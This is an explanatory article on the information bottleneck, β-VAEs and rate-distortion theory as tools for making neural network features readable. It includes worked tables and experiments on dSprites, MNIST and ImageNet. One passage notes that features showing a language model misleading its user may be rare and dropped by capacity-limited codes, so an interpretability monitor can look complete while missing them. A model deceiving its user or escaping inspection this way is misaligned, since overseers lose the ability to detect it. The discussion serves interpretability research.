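# Capacity limits and readable features: the information bottleneck as a tool for interpretability

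## The claim and the steps it rests on

Interpretability research studies what information trained neural networks extract from an input and how that information shapes the output. Most of this research begins after training, but some researchers would rather change the training itself. One way is to limit how much information about the input can pass through part of the network. This idea is closely related to the information bottleneck, a principle that Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed around 2000. It holds that a good description of data keeps what matters for a purpose and discards as much of the rest as possible.

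Networks trained under the capacity limit on small, computer-drawn images often learn an internal description in which one number tracks an object's position and another its size, even though the training data did not label these properties. Some researchers hope that the same limit could make large models, including language models, easier to interpret. That hope combines several claims of different strength, and readers can easily mistake support for one claim for support for all of them.

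### Why researchers want readable features

A layer of a neural network holds a list of numbers, one for each neuron. The simplest way to read it would be to find out what each neuron stands for, but often a neuron doesn't stand for a single thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a neuron or feature monosemantic if it stands for one concept. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. The survey treats this as a hypothesis and cites work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature.

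One response is to leave the trained network unchanged and search its activations for better units than neurons. The best-known tools are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a much longer list with few non-zero entries. But according to the same survey, many of the features they extract may be illusory or have no causal effect on the network's behaviour.

The alternative is to build a constraint into training, so that researchers can study the network's own parts instead of an approximation fitted later. Earlier attempts have had drawbacks. The SoLU activation function makes the neurons in a layer compete, and more of them came to represent single concepts. However, the network also packed many features into weakly active neurons, and a later normalisation step amplified those signals again. Training with most weights held at zero yields much smaller and cleaner circuits,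 but it reduces performance, and researchers have struggled to preserve the benefit beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A limit or penalty on information is another constraint of this kind, and researchers are now trying it on modern architectures. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) penalizes the information that attention carries between image patches in a vision transformer, with interpretability as the stated goal. When the penalty is high, the network processes each patch independently. As the penalty falls, researchers can see which attention heads become active first.

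### Encoder, decoder and the price of information

In an example dataset, each image shows one soft white blob on a black square canvas. Each image has thousands of pixels, but only the blob's horizontal position x and vertical position y differ from one image to the next. These are the factors of variation, the quantities that generated the data.

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learns to compress such images. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. The list is the code, and each number in it is a latent. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, adds noise in between. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, both of which depend on the image, and the decoder receives

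$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The noise in one latent is independent of the noise in the others, an assumption known as a diagonal posterior. The decoder turns z into a probability distribution over images, p(image | z). In a later tutorial, Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the two networks as coupled models, with the encoder an approximate inverse of the decoder.

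The noise is what makes the latents a limited channel. If σ is large, the decoder cannot tell nearby positions of the blob apart. Mutual information measures how much of the image gets through:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\right]$$

In this formula x stands for the whole image, and the fraction compares how often an image and a code occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. The rate of a code is its mutual information with the input, in bits or nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). *Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) describes the two extremes: the rate is zero if the code ignores the image, and it equals the entropy of the data if the code is a copy of the image, in which case the encoder has done nothing useful.

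Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so a VAE charges for something easier. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between q and p is zero only when the two are the same. In a VAE, q is the distribution that the encoder outputs for one image, and p is a fixed reference called the prior, usually a standard normal distribution for every latent. If q is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence for one latent is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information about the image. If a latent encodes the blob's horizontal position with σ = 0.1, and its means are spread out so that μ² averages 0.99, its divergence averages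 about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. That is the information needed to pick out one of ten equally likely values, and encoding the position more precisely, with a smaller σ, would increase it.

Averaged over the dataset, this KL term equals the mutual information plus a penalty for any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) set out in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. The KL term is therefore an upper bound on the rate. Training minimises the sum

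$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x\,|\,z)\right]}_{\text{distortion}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]}_{\text{KL term}}$$

Distortion is the error left when the decoder rebuilds the image, and β is the price of information. At β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, made the price adjustable and argued for setting it above 1, which gives a smaller capacity. (Tishby's papers put the multiplier on the other term, so there a larger β means a looser limit.)

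A low loss does not guarantee an informative code. In a toy experiment, Alemi and colleagues generated data from a hidden variable with two values and chose the noise so that the data carried 0.5 nats about it. An ordinary VAE with a very flexible decoder matched the distribution of the data, but its code had a rate of only 0.0002 nats, so it carried almost no information about the data. When they trained the same model towards a rate of 0.5 nats, the code split into two clusters that closely matched the hidden variable.

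### The blob at two prices

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained an ordinary VAE and a β-VAE with β = 150, each with ten latents, on images of the blob. To see what each latent did, they encoded one image, varied each latent in turn from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and looked at the decoder's output.

The ordinary VAE spread the two factors over four latents. Across much of the code, a small change in a latent moved the blob a small distance, but at certain points it made the blob jump by a large or inconsistent distance. Images near these points were often poor, and some had two blobs. The β-VAE used two latents, and small steps along either moved the blob smoothly.

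This example uses about the simplest dataset possible, and the figure of 150 applies only to it. Higgins and colleagues used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities, and they explain that the best value depends on both the data and the architecture. A higher β also makes reconstructions less accurate, because the code loses detail that the decoder would need to make them sharp.

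### Factor-aligned and inspectable

Two different properties make the β-VAE's code attractive, and the blob makes it easy to confuse them.

A code is factor-aligned, or "disentangled" in the literature, if each latent responds to one factor and hardly to the others. Locatello and colleagues note that most researchers share this intuition, though there is no formal definition that everyone accepts. Statistical independence between latents is not enough to make a code factor-aligned. Higgins and colleagues point out that older methods such as principal component analysis also produce independent latents, which generally do not match the factors.

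A feature is inspectable if a person can say what it stands for and predict what changing it does, so inspectability depends on people as well as on the network. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) ran two similar checks on features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the feature was active, and whether altering the feature changed the model's behaviour in the way its label suggested. For image models, in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave people a control for each latent and asked them to adjust the controls until the picture matched a target. The researchers devised this test because the standard scores for disentanglement require known factors and,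 to their knowledge, nobody had compared those scores with human understanding.

Either property can occur without the other. Suppose one latent moves the blob along the rising diagonal and a second moves it along the falling diagonal. Each latent mixes x and y, so the code is not factor-aligned, but a person could learn to use it in under a minute.

Suppose that a latent depends on x alone, but that the encoder has cut the canvas into twenty vertical strips and numbered them in random order. Moving the blob up or down leaves the latent unchanged, so it counts as factor-aligned, but a person who increases the latent slightly can't predict where the blob will land. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, argue more generally that disentanglement is too weak to ensure interpretability, which also requires a match with the concepts of the particular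 person reading the code. A capacity limit discourages random numbering, because under heavy noise the decoder confuses neighbouring values of a latent, and this does less damage if those values stand for similar images.

### Five steps

The hope that a capacity limit will make large models readable breaks down into five claims, each of which could fail while others hold.

1. A limited code keeps some factors and drops others in a predictable order. The blob cannot show this, because its two factors matter about equally. On dSprites, a set of simple rendered shapes, Burgess and colleagues found that position came first and rotation last as they raised the capacity.

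2. The factors that the code keeps get separate latents. A smooth map of the blob's positions is not enough for this, since the diagonal code is just as smooth. Burgess and colleagues put forward the hypothesis that the latents line up because factors contribute unequally to the reconstruction, and because a diagonal posterior can give them different precision only in different latents. By that reasoning the blob is an awkward example. On a square canvas, x and y contribute about equally, so it is hard to see what would favour them over the diagonals.

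3. Those latents are the true factors, the ones that generated the data. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any set of independent factors there are infinitely many ways to remix them completely that leave the distribution of images unchanged. A method that sees only images cannot tell the original factors from the remixed ones, unless it brings in assumptions about the model and the data.

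4. A person can read them. With the blob this seems to come free, because people already have words for left, right, up and down. Higgins and colleagues simply assume that the generating factors are interpretable. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may rely on concepts for which people have no natural description.

5. All this carries over to large models. Nobody has a list of the factors that generated the text on the internet, so there is no answer key to check against. The kind of scarcity may differ too. The β-VAE had ten latents for two factors, so it was short of information and had dimensions to spare. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a language model is short of dimensions, and putting a price on information need not cure mixing that comes from that shortage.

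A failure at step 3 may matter less for interpretability than it seems. The diagonal code misses the true factors but would still help someone who wanted to understand or control the blob. A failure at step 4 is more serious, because a code can recover every true factor and still be of little use to someone trying to read it.

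## Which factors a limited code keeps

A limited code has to leave something out, and the hope for readable features starts from the claim that researchers can predict what it will leave out. For one idealised kind of data, they can predict this exactly using rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. Claude Shannon began the theory in 1948 and developed it in 1959.

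### The least information for a given error

Suppose an encoder describes a quantity X, and a decoder turns the description into an estimate X̂. Shannon asked how few bits the description needs if the average error may not exceed some amount D. The answer is the rate-distortion function:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x}|x)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\,\le\, D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Here d is the measure of error, such as the squared difference, and the minimum runs over every rule for producing x̂ from x that keeps the average error within D. No code can use fewer bits than R(D), but codes that encode long sequences of samples together can get arbitrarily close to it.

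Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their textbook, derive the function for squared error and a quantity with a normal distribution of variance σ². Mutual information is the uncertainty about X before the decoder has the code, minus the uncertainty afterwards. For a normal distribution the first of these is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). What remains unknown afterwards is the error X − X̂. Its average square is at most D, and no distribution with that average square is more uncertain than a normal one, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). Subtracting gives a lower bound on the rate, and a code with normally distributed errors reaches it:

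$$R(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D} \quad\text{for } D \le \sigma^2$$

For larger D the rate is zero, because a decoder that always guesses the average needs no bits and has an error of σ².

Each bit therefore cuts the squared error to a quarter. A one-bit code that records only whether X is above or below its average leaves an error of 0.36σ² instead of 0.25σ². Reaching 0.25σ² requires encoding many samples together. For a VAE, 0.25σ² is the relevant figure because the KL term bounds mutual information and doesn't count the bits of an actual file.

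### One water level for all factors

Now let the data consist of several independent normal factors with variances σᵢ², and let the total error be the sum of their squared errors Dᵢ. Factor i needs ½ ln(σᵢ²/Dᵢ) nats. To find the cheapest way of dividing a fixed total error among the factors, Cover and Thomas add the constraint with a multiplier λ and set the derivative to zero:

$$J = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i} + \lambda\sum_i D_i, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial D_i} = -\frac{1}{2D_i} + \lambda = 0$$

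The solution is Dᵢ = 1/(2λ), which is the same for every factor. Call this common error θ. A factor whose variance is smaller than θ is an exception, since guessing its average already gives an error of only σᵢ². It gets no bits, and its error stays at σᵢ². The complete rule is

$$D_i = \min(\theta, \sigma_i^2), \qquad R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

Engineers call it reverse water-filling. The variances are like columns of different heights standing in water of depth θ. The code describes only the columns that rise above the surface, and lowering the water brings more of them into view. For three factors with variances 16, 4 and 1, the rule gives:

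| Water level θ | Bits for variance 16 | Bits for variance 4 | Bits for variance 1 | Total bits | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |

The factors enter the code in order of variance, largest first. The second factor enters when the first has only one bit, and from then on the two gain bits equally. This is because an extra bit removes three quarters of a factor's remaining error, so it always reduces the total error most when it goes to the factor with the most error left.

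If the quantities are correlated, the same rule applies to the principal directions of the data, the uncorrelated axes that principal component analysis finds.

### The price of information as the water level

A β-VAE has no fixed budget of bits. It pays a price β for each nat, and this price turns out to be the water level. Suppose the decoder's output is normal with variance 1. The distortion term of the loss is then half the squared error, plus a constant. For one factor the loss is

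$$\tfrac{1}{2}D_i + \beta\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\sigma_i^2}{D_i}$$

and its derivative, ½ − β/(2Dᵢ), is zero at Dᵢ = β. A factor with variance 4 thus gets less and less of the code as β rises towards 4, and nothing from there on.

This also helps explain why no single β suits every dataset. Doubling the contrast of all images quadruples every variance, so the same β drops fewer factors.

The calculation assumes an ideal code, but Wang and Ziyin (2022), in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model*, proved that a linear VAE, whose encoder and decoder only take weighted sums, has its lowest loss at the same solution. With a decoder variance of 1, the code drops every principal direction with variance below β. This is called posterior collapse, because the encoder outputs the prior for that latent whatever the image. The code keeps a direction with variance v above β, and its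 latent has noise σ = √(β/v). The latent with σ = 0.1 in the earlier example would therefore encode a direction whose variance is a hundred times β, and the 2.3 nats it uses are half the natural logarithm of 100.

Wang and Ziyin also compare reducing the number of latents in a VAE with raising β. Both remove the weakest directions, but only raising β also shrinks the rest. Changing the variance of the prior does not affect which directions collapse.

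The proof covers only linear networks, but the thresholds seem to hold roughly for nonlinear ones too. Wang and Ziyin trained nonlinear VAEs with five latents on MNIST images of handwritten digits. The linear formula gave thresholds of 5.12, 3.74, 3.25, 2.84 and 2.57 for the five strongest directions. The trained model stopped using its code altogether at around β = 5, and as β passed the lower thresholds its generated digits became blurrier and less varied.

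The amount of training data also affects which factors a code keeps. Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, analysed a linear VAE whose data contained one hidden signal and background noise. With unlimited data, the model's rate was ½ ln(v/β), where v is the variance of signal and noise together, and it fell to zero once β reached v. This is the same curve as for a normal source, and no amount of data can recover the signal when β is above v. With less data, the signal disappeared at a lower β. They also found that, given unlimited data, the model recovered the signal best when β equalled the variance of the noise. Their derivation uses the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but their simulations agreed closely with it. Nonlinear VAEs trained on MNIST and on images of clothing showed qualitatively the same pattern.

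### Position first, rotation last

These results concern directions in pixel space, but a factor of variation is rarely a single direction. As a shape slides across a canvas, some pixels turn on and others turn off, so the images trace a curve through many directions. To find out which factors a limited code keeps, researchers need an experiment that measures the information about each factor separately.

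Burgess and colleagues ran an experiment on dSprites, whose images show a white shape on a black background and vary in horizontal and vertical position, scale, shape and rotation. Their model received the true values of these factors instead of an image. It multiplied each value by a learned number, added noise of a learned strength, and passed the result to a decoder that drew the picture. Each factor had its own noisy channel, so the researchers could measure its KL term directly. During training they raised the target for the total KL from 0.5 to 25 nats.

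Below about 5 nats, the model encoded only the two position factors and divided the capacity equally between them. The reconstructions were blurs in the right place. The model began to encode scale at about 6 nats. In the sample reconstructions, the blurs had the right size at 7.3 nats, the correct shape appeared at 15.4, and the correct rotation appeared at 23.8.

Water-filling gives equal capacity to two factors of equal variance, which matches the equal split between the position factors. The later factors entered at distinct points, as they do in the table above. The order makes sense in terms of pixels, because if the decoder misplaces a small shape by a few pixels, it gets most of the shape wrong, whereas turning a square slightly too far causes errors only along the outline.

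The experiment supports the claim about order, but it can't show that latents line up with factors, because the researchers had given each factor its own channel. The same model also went through all the capacities in turn, so what it learned at one could influence what it did at the next.

The figures in nats also need some care, because the KL term counts mismatch with the prior as well as information about the image. dSprites contains 737,280 images, one for each combination of factor values, so 13.5 nats are enough to identify any of them exactly. The model's KL term was 23.8 nats by the time it drew rotation correctly, so at least 10 of those nats came from the mismatch. Jacobsen and Duraisamy (2021), in *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders*, call the rate-distortion curve of a VAE an analogy for this reason. The order in which the factors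 enter is more informative than the exact capacities.

### Raising the capacity during training

Burgess and colleagues turned the experiment into a training method for ordinary images, which later authors call AnnealedVAE. Instead of charging a fixed price for information, it sets a target C for the KL term and raises the target during training. The model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x\,|\,z)\right] - \gamma\,\left|D_{\mathrm{KL}} - C\right|$$

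The experiments used a γ of 1000, large enough to hold the KL term close to C. For dSprites, C rose linearly from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 training steps, and for celebrity photographs it rose to 50 nats.

Early in training, the bottleneck is tight, and the model encodes only the factors with the largest effect. As C rises, the model can add weaker factors while keeping the latents it has already learned. By the end, it has enough capacity for sharp reconstructions, unlike a β-VAE with a fixed high β. On a coloured version of dSprites, the method produced separate latents for the two position factors, scale, shape and rotation, and three more for colour. The remaining two of its ten latents carried almost no information. On images of chairs, whose true factors are unknown, changing individual latents altered features such as viewing angle, size and leg style.

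Lowering β has much the same effect as raising the capacity target. Sankarapandian and Kulis (2021), in *β-Annealed Variational Autoencoder for glitches*, trained a β-VAE on dSprites while reducing β from 100 to 1, and its latents became active one at a time, in order of how much they improved reconstruction. This model had to encode the images itself, so the staggered order does not depend on giving the model the true factors.

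They then tried both schedules on spectrograms of glitches, the disturbances that can hide or imitate signals in gravitational-wave detectors. A linear classifier had to identify 22 types of glitch from the code alone. It was right 61% of the time when the β-VAE had a fixed penalty weight, 80% with the rising capacity target and 82% with the falling penalty weight. The code learned with the fixed weight evidently lacked information that the classifier needed.

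A schedule changes how a model reaches its final capacity, but the model still omits any factor too weak to be worth encoding at that capacity.

### Important means costly in pixels

In all these examples, a factor's importance is the error caused by leaving it out, and for images the usual measure of error compares pixels. Suppose a ball covers 20 pixels, while a passing shadow covers 2,000 pixels and changes each of them by a fifth as much. The shadow's total squared effect is four times the ball's, so a limited code will leave out the ball before the shadow, even if the ball is all anyone cares about.

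The chapter *Representation Learning* in the textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), shows an autoencoder that had to encode a robot's view of a ping pong ball. The ball mattered for the robot's task, but it was missing from the reconstruction. The same robot could work with larger objects, such as baseballs.

In *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, Dittadi (2023) explains the problem using two factors with the same number of possible values, the colour of the background and the colour of a small cube. Both take the same number of bits to describe, but the background affects far more pixels, so a tight code will ignore the cube's colour. He saw a related failure in some of his own β-VAEs, trained with β = 4 on a robot scene. They left out a cube's rotation and reconstructed the cube as a cylinder of the correct colour in the correct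 place, roughly the average of the cube over all its rotations. This is an informal observation that he left out of the published study, but it shows that a dropped factor can be misleading, because the cylinder looks like a plausible object and nothing in the picture indicates that a property is missing.

The mismatch can be large on natural images. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, split photographs from TinyImagenet into principal directions. A classifier given only the strongest directions, with 90% of the pixel variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one given only the weakest directions, with 20% of the variance, reached 55% (the two sets overlap slightly). The autoencoders they trained learned the strongest directions first.

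The same study found much better agreement for images without a background, where the directions that matter for reconstruction were largely the ones that matter for classification, even in a short code. Agreement worsened with backgrounds, higher resolution and finer categories. The blob and dSprites both have plain black backgrounds, so much of the early evidence for β-VAEs comes from the kind of image where the factors that most affect the pixels are most likely to be the ones that matter to people.

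A different measure of error gives a different order. Cover and Thomas point out that shifting a speech recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, although it sounds almost the same. Squared error can also be small when a visible feature is missing. *Deep Learning* describes models that generate heads but often omit the ears when trained on squared error, because ears are about as bright as the skin around them. Adding an adversarial loss, in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, brings the ears back, because their shape and position make them easy to recognise. The factors a limited code keeps therefore depend as much on the researcher's choice of error measure as on the data.

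### Rare factors

The loss is also an average over the dataset, which puts factors that seldom vary at a disadvantage. Take a yes/no factor that is on in a fraction p of the images, and suppose that switching it on changes the image by a squared distance of 1. If the code ignores the factor, the best the decoder can do is to draw the average, which gives a squared error of p(1 − p) and a loss of half that. If the code records the factor exactly, the error disappears, but the code needs H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) nats on average, at a price of β each. Exact coding is better than ignoring the factor when

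$$\beta < \frac{p(1-p)}{2H(p)}$$

| How often the factor is on | Loss if ignored | Nats to record it | Exact coding is better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.125 | 0.69 | β ≈ 0.18 |
| Once in a thousand | 0.0005 | 0.0079 | β ≈ 0.063 |
| Once in a million | 0.0000005 | 0.000015 | β ≈ 0.034 |

Rarity lowers the threshold much less than it lowers the loss from ignoring the factor. Between the first row and the second, the loss falls 250-fold, while the threshold falls to about a third. Ignoring a rare factor adds little to the average loss, but encoding it also takes little capacity on average, because the code rarely has to report it. Variance alone predicts the threshold poorly, since a normal factor with the same variance as the once-in-a-thousand factor would drop out at β = 0.001.

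The size of a factor's effect on the image matters more than how often the factor is on, because the threshold is proportional to the squared distance. A factor that is on half the time but changes the image by half as much has a threshold of 0.045, so it disappears before the rare factor as β rises.

These thresholds compare only two options. A code that records the factor unreliably can remain worthwhile at higher β, up to 0.25 for the common factor and about 0.072 for the once-in-a-thousand one. Both figures assume an ideal code, which a VAE can't outperform.

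When β is below the threshold, the best possible code would include the rare factor, but training may still fail to find it because recording it reduces the loss very little. At β = 0.03, recording the common factor lowers the average loss by about 0.10, and recording the once-in-a-thousand factor lowers it by about 0.00026, some 400 times less. A dataset of 10,000 images would also contain only about ten examples of the rare factor.

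This result is awkward for safety because the features a safety researcher most wants to see, such as a sign that a model has recognised a dangerous request or is misleading its user, may be rare in ordinary data. In a language model the relevant error is in predicted text or reconstructed activations instead of pixels, but the same reasoning applies. A rare feature has a fair chance of being kept if it has a large effect on that error, but one that changes only a few words is among the first to be dropped, even if the change matters a great deal to people.

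How serious the omission is depends on where the bottleneck is. If it is part of the network and everything must pass through it, a feature the code drops can't influence later layers or the output. The model may become less capable, but the code contains everything the later layers receive. If researchers fit a limited code to the activations of a finished model, the model still has the dropped feature and can use it. The code will look complete to a reader while leaving out part of what drives the behaviour.

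Researchers can counteract the bias in two ways, but both require knowing which feature they are worried about. Adding examples until the feature is on half the time raises the threshold from 0.063 to 0.18 and makes the feature much easier to learn. Weighting the errors the feature causes ten times as heavily raises the threshold tenfold.

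## Keeping what predicts a target: the information bottleneck

A code trained to rebuild images drops the robot's ping pong ball because the ball covers few pixels. The natural remedy is to score the code on the robot's task instead. In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) identify the same problem in rate-distortion theory, which requires a measure of error to be chosen first. If that measure is arbitrary, so is the choice of features to keep. They give the example of a speech transcript, which contains far less information than the sound wave but keeps every word. It is an excellent summary for someone who wants the words, but useless for identifying the speaker. They propose naming a second variable Y, the target, and treating as relevant whatever in the input X helps to predict Y.

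### Paying for X, earning on Y

The best code Z is the one that maximises

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term is the information the code carries about the target, and the second is the rate multiplied by its weight, β. Tishby and colleagues use a multiplier that equals 1/β in this notation. The encoder's only input is X, so each nat the code carries about X can provide at most one nat about Y. So when β is 1 or more, no code scores higher than one that carries no information.

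The optimal encoder satisfies

$$p(z\,|\,x) = \frac{p(z)}{N(x)}\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(y\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(y\,|\,z)\,\big]\right)$$

where N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence compares two predictions of the target, one made from the full input and one made from the codeword z. The encoder prefers codewords that lead to nearly the same prediction as the input itself.

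Suppose a codeword implies a 90% chance that the ball is on the left. An image that also implies 90% has a divergence of zero from this codeword, so its exponential factor is 1. An image that implies 50% has a divergence of 0.51 nats, so its factor is 0.36 at β = 0.5 and 0.006 at β = 0.1. The two images therefore often share a codeword at β = 0.5 but hardly ever do at β = 0.1.

The equation is called self-consistent because p(z) and p(y | z) on the right depend on the encoder on the left, so it does not give the encoder outright. For variables with finitely many values, Tishby and colleagues compute p(z), p(y | z) and the encoder in turn, each from the latest version of the others, until they stop changing.

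The right-hand side depends on the input only through p(y | x), so two images that lead to the same prediction get the same distribution over codewords, however different they look. If the target is the ball's position, moving the large shadow across the floor doesn't change the code, whereas a reconstruction code would have encoded the shadow instead of the ball.

The choice of target now determines what the code keeps, as the error measure did before, and it brings a similar risk. The optimal code omits a feature that does not help to predict Y, even if people care about it, whatever weight is given to compression.

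### The Gaussian case

*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the problem exactly for inputs and targets that are jointly normal. The solution uses canonical correlations, a standard tool in statistics. The first canonical correlation, ρ₁, is the highest possible correlation between a weighted sum of the inputs and a weighted sum of the targets. The later ones, ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, are defined the same way, but using only sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

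Each of these directions can be treated separately. Let s be the share of a direction's variance that the code captures. The code then carries −½ ln(1 − s) nats about the input and −½ ln(1 − ρ²s) nats about the target. For a very small s these are about ½s and ½ρ²s, so the first sliver of information about X brings ρ² times as much information about Y. It is worth its price only if

$$\rho_i^2 > \beta$$

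Later slivers bring less, and the code stops adding precision when the gain has fallen to the price. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rate for a direction that the code keeps:

$$R_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-\beta)\,\rho_i^2}{\beta\,(1-\rho_i^2)}$$

For three directions with correlations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the squares are 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09:

| Price β | Nats for ρ = 0.9 | Nats for ρ = 0.6 | Nats for ρ = 0.3 | Total rate | Nats about the target |
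|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1.42 | 0.41 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 3.70 | 1.02 |

The input contains 1.10 nats of information about the target. At β = 0.2, the code keeps two directions and three quarters of that information. Lowering β to 0.05 doubles the rate and adds another 0.19 nats about the target.

The directions enter one at a time, as in reverse water-filling, but their variance no longer matters. A direction can account for most of the variance in the images and still have zero correlation with the target. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) points out that the standard bottleneck also extracts the same features however the input is rescaled. The paper counts this as a drawback, because a feature with a tiny range is easy to disturb.

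### A bound that networks can minimise

Both mutual information terms are too hard to compute for a deep network and real images. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced each with a bound that can be optimized during training.

For the target term they use a decoder network q(y | z), which approximates the true distribution p(y | z). A KL divergence is never negative, so on average q cannot give the correct targets a higher log-probability than p does. This gives

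$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y\,|\,z)\right] + H(Y)$$

The entropy H(Y) is a property of the data, so training can ignore it. For the rate they use the same upper bound as a VAE, the average KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution r(z). Together the two bounds give a loss:

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y\,|\,z)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\right]$$

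This is the β-VAE loss, except that the decoder predicts y instead of rebuilding x.

Alemi and colleagues trained an MNIST digit classifier with a bottleneck of 256 latents. At β = 0.001 it misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. Above about β = 0.01 the error rose steeply, because the code then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

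They also put a bottleneck on top of features from a trained ImageNet classifier, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. At β = 0.01, the code used about 45 bits per image and reached 80.1% accuracy. With no penalty on information, it used more than 10,000 bits and reached 78.9%. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so even the 45-bit code may have held a good deal of other information, although 45 bits is only an upper bound.

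Those results show that a classifier can do without most of the information in an image. Alemi and colleagues did not test whether a person could read what is left.

### When the input settles the target

In most classification tasks each image has one correct label, so X determines Y. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved that a copy of the label is then an optimal code under the exact objective for every β between 0 and 1. Unlike in the Gaussian table, changing β does not produce a series of coarser and finer codes.

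Codes with intermediate rates exist, but they need not be interesting. One outputs the label for a random fraction of the images and a blank for the rest. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that no code with the same rate carries more information about the label. The same difficulties hold approximately when the input almost determines the target.

An ideal bottleneck for classification leaves only the label in the layer, which is a poor outcome for interpretability. The layer is easy to read, but a researcher could have read the label from the output. The researcher wants to know how the network reached the label, and the bottleneck removes that information from the layer.

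A β-VAE is the case in which the target is the image itself. Alemi and colleagues derive its loss from their bounds, but the correspondence does not extend to the exact objective. If Y = X, that objective becomes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z) = (1-\beta)\, I(X;Z)$$

The best code keeps everything when β is below 1 and nothing when β is above 1, so no factor enters the code before any other. A β of 150, which gave tidy results on the blob, should leave the code empty.

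The β-VAE avoids this because its decoder is restricted to treating pixels as independent given the code. When the code carries one nat about the blob's position, the prediction improves for hundreds of pixels, and the loss counts each improvement separately. One nat of code can therefore reduce the reconstruction loss by far more than one nat, which is why values of β well above 1 make sense. The same pixel errors determine the order in which factors enter the code.

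*Learning Sparse Latent Representations with the Deep Copula Information Bottleneck* (2018) makes a related point about the trainable bottleneck in general. Stretching the scale of a continuous target leaves mutual information unchanged but changes the decoder's log-probabilities. The bound therefore depends partly on an error measure, a dependence Tishby and colleagues wanted to remove.

### Relabelling the code changes nothing

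The information bottleneck is a principled criterion for what information a code should keep. A proof of only a few lines shows that it doesn't determine how the code should arrange that information.

Let g be any invertible map, and let Z′ = g(Z) be the relabelled code. Anyone who has Z can compute Z′ without looking at the input again, and processing a code cannot add information about the input. So I(X;Z′) ≤ I(X;Z). But g is invertible, so anyone who has Z′ can also recover Z, and I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Z′). The two must be equal. The same argument with Y in place of X shows that I(Z′;Y) = I(Z;Y). Therefore

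$$I(Z';Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z') \;=\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

for every invertible g and every price β.

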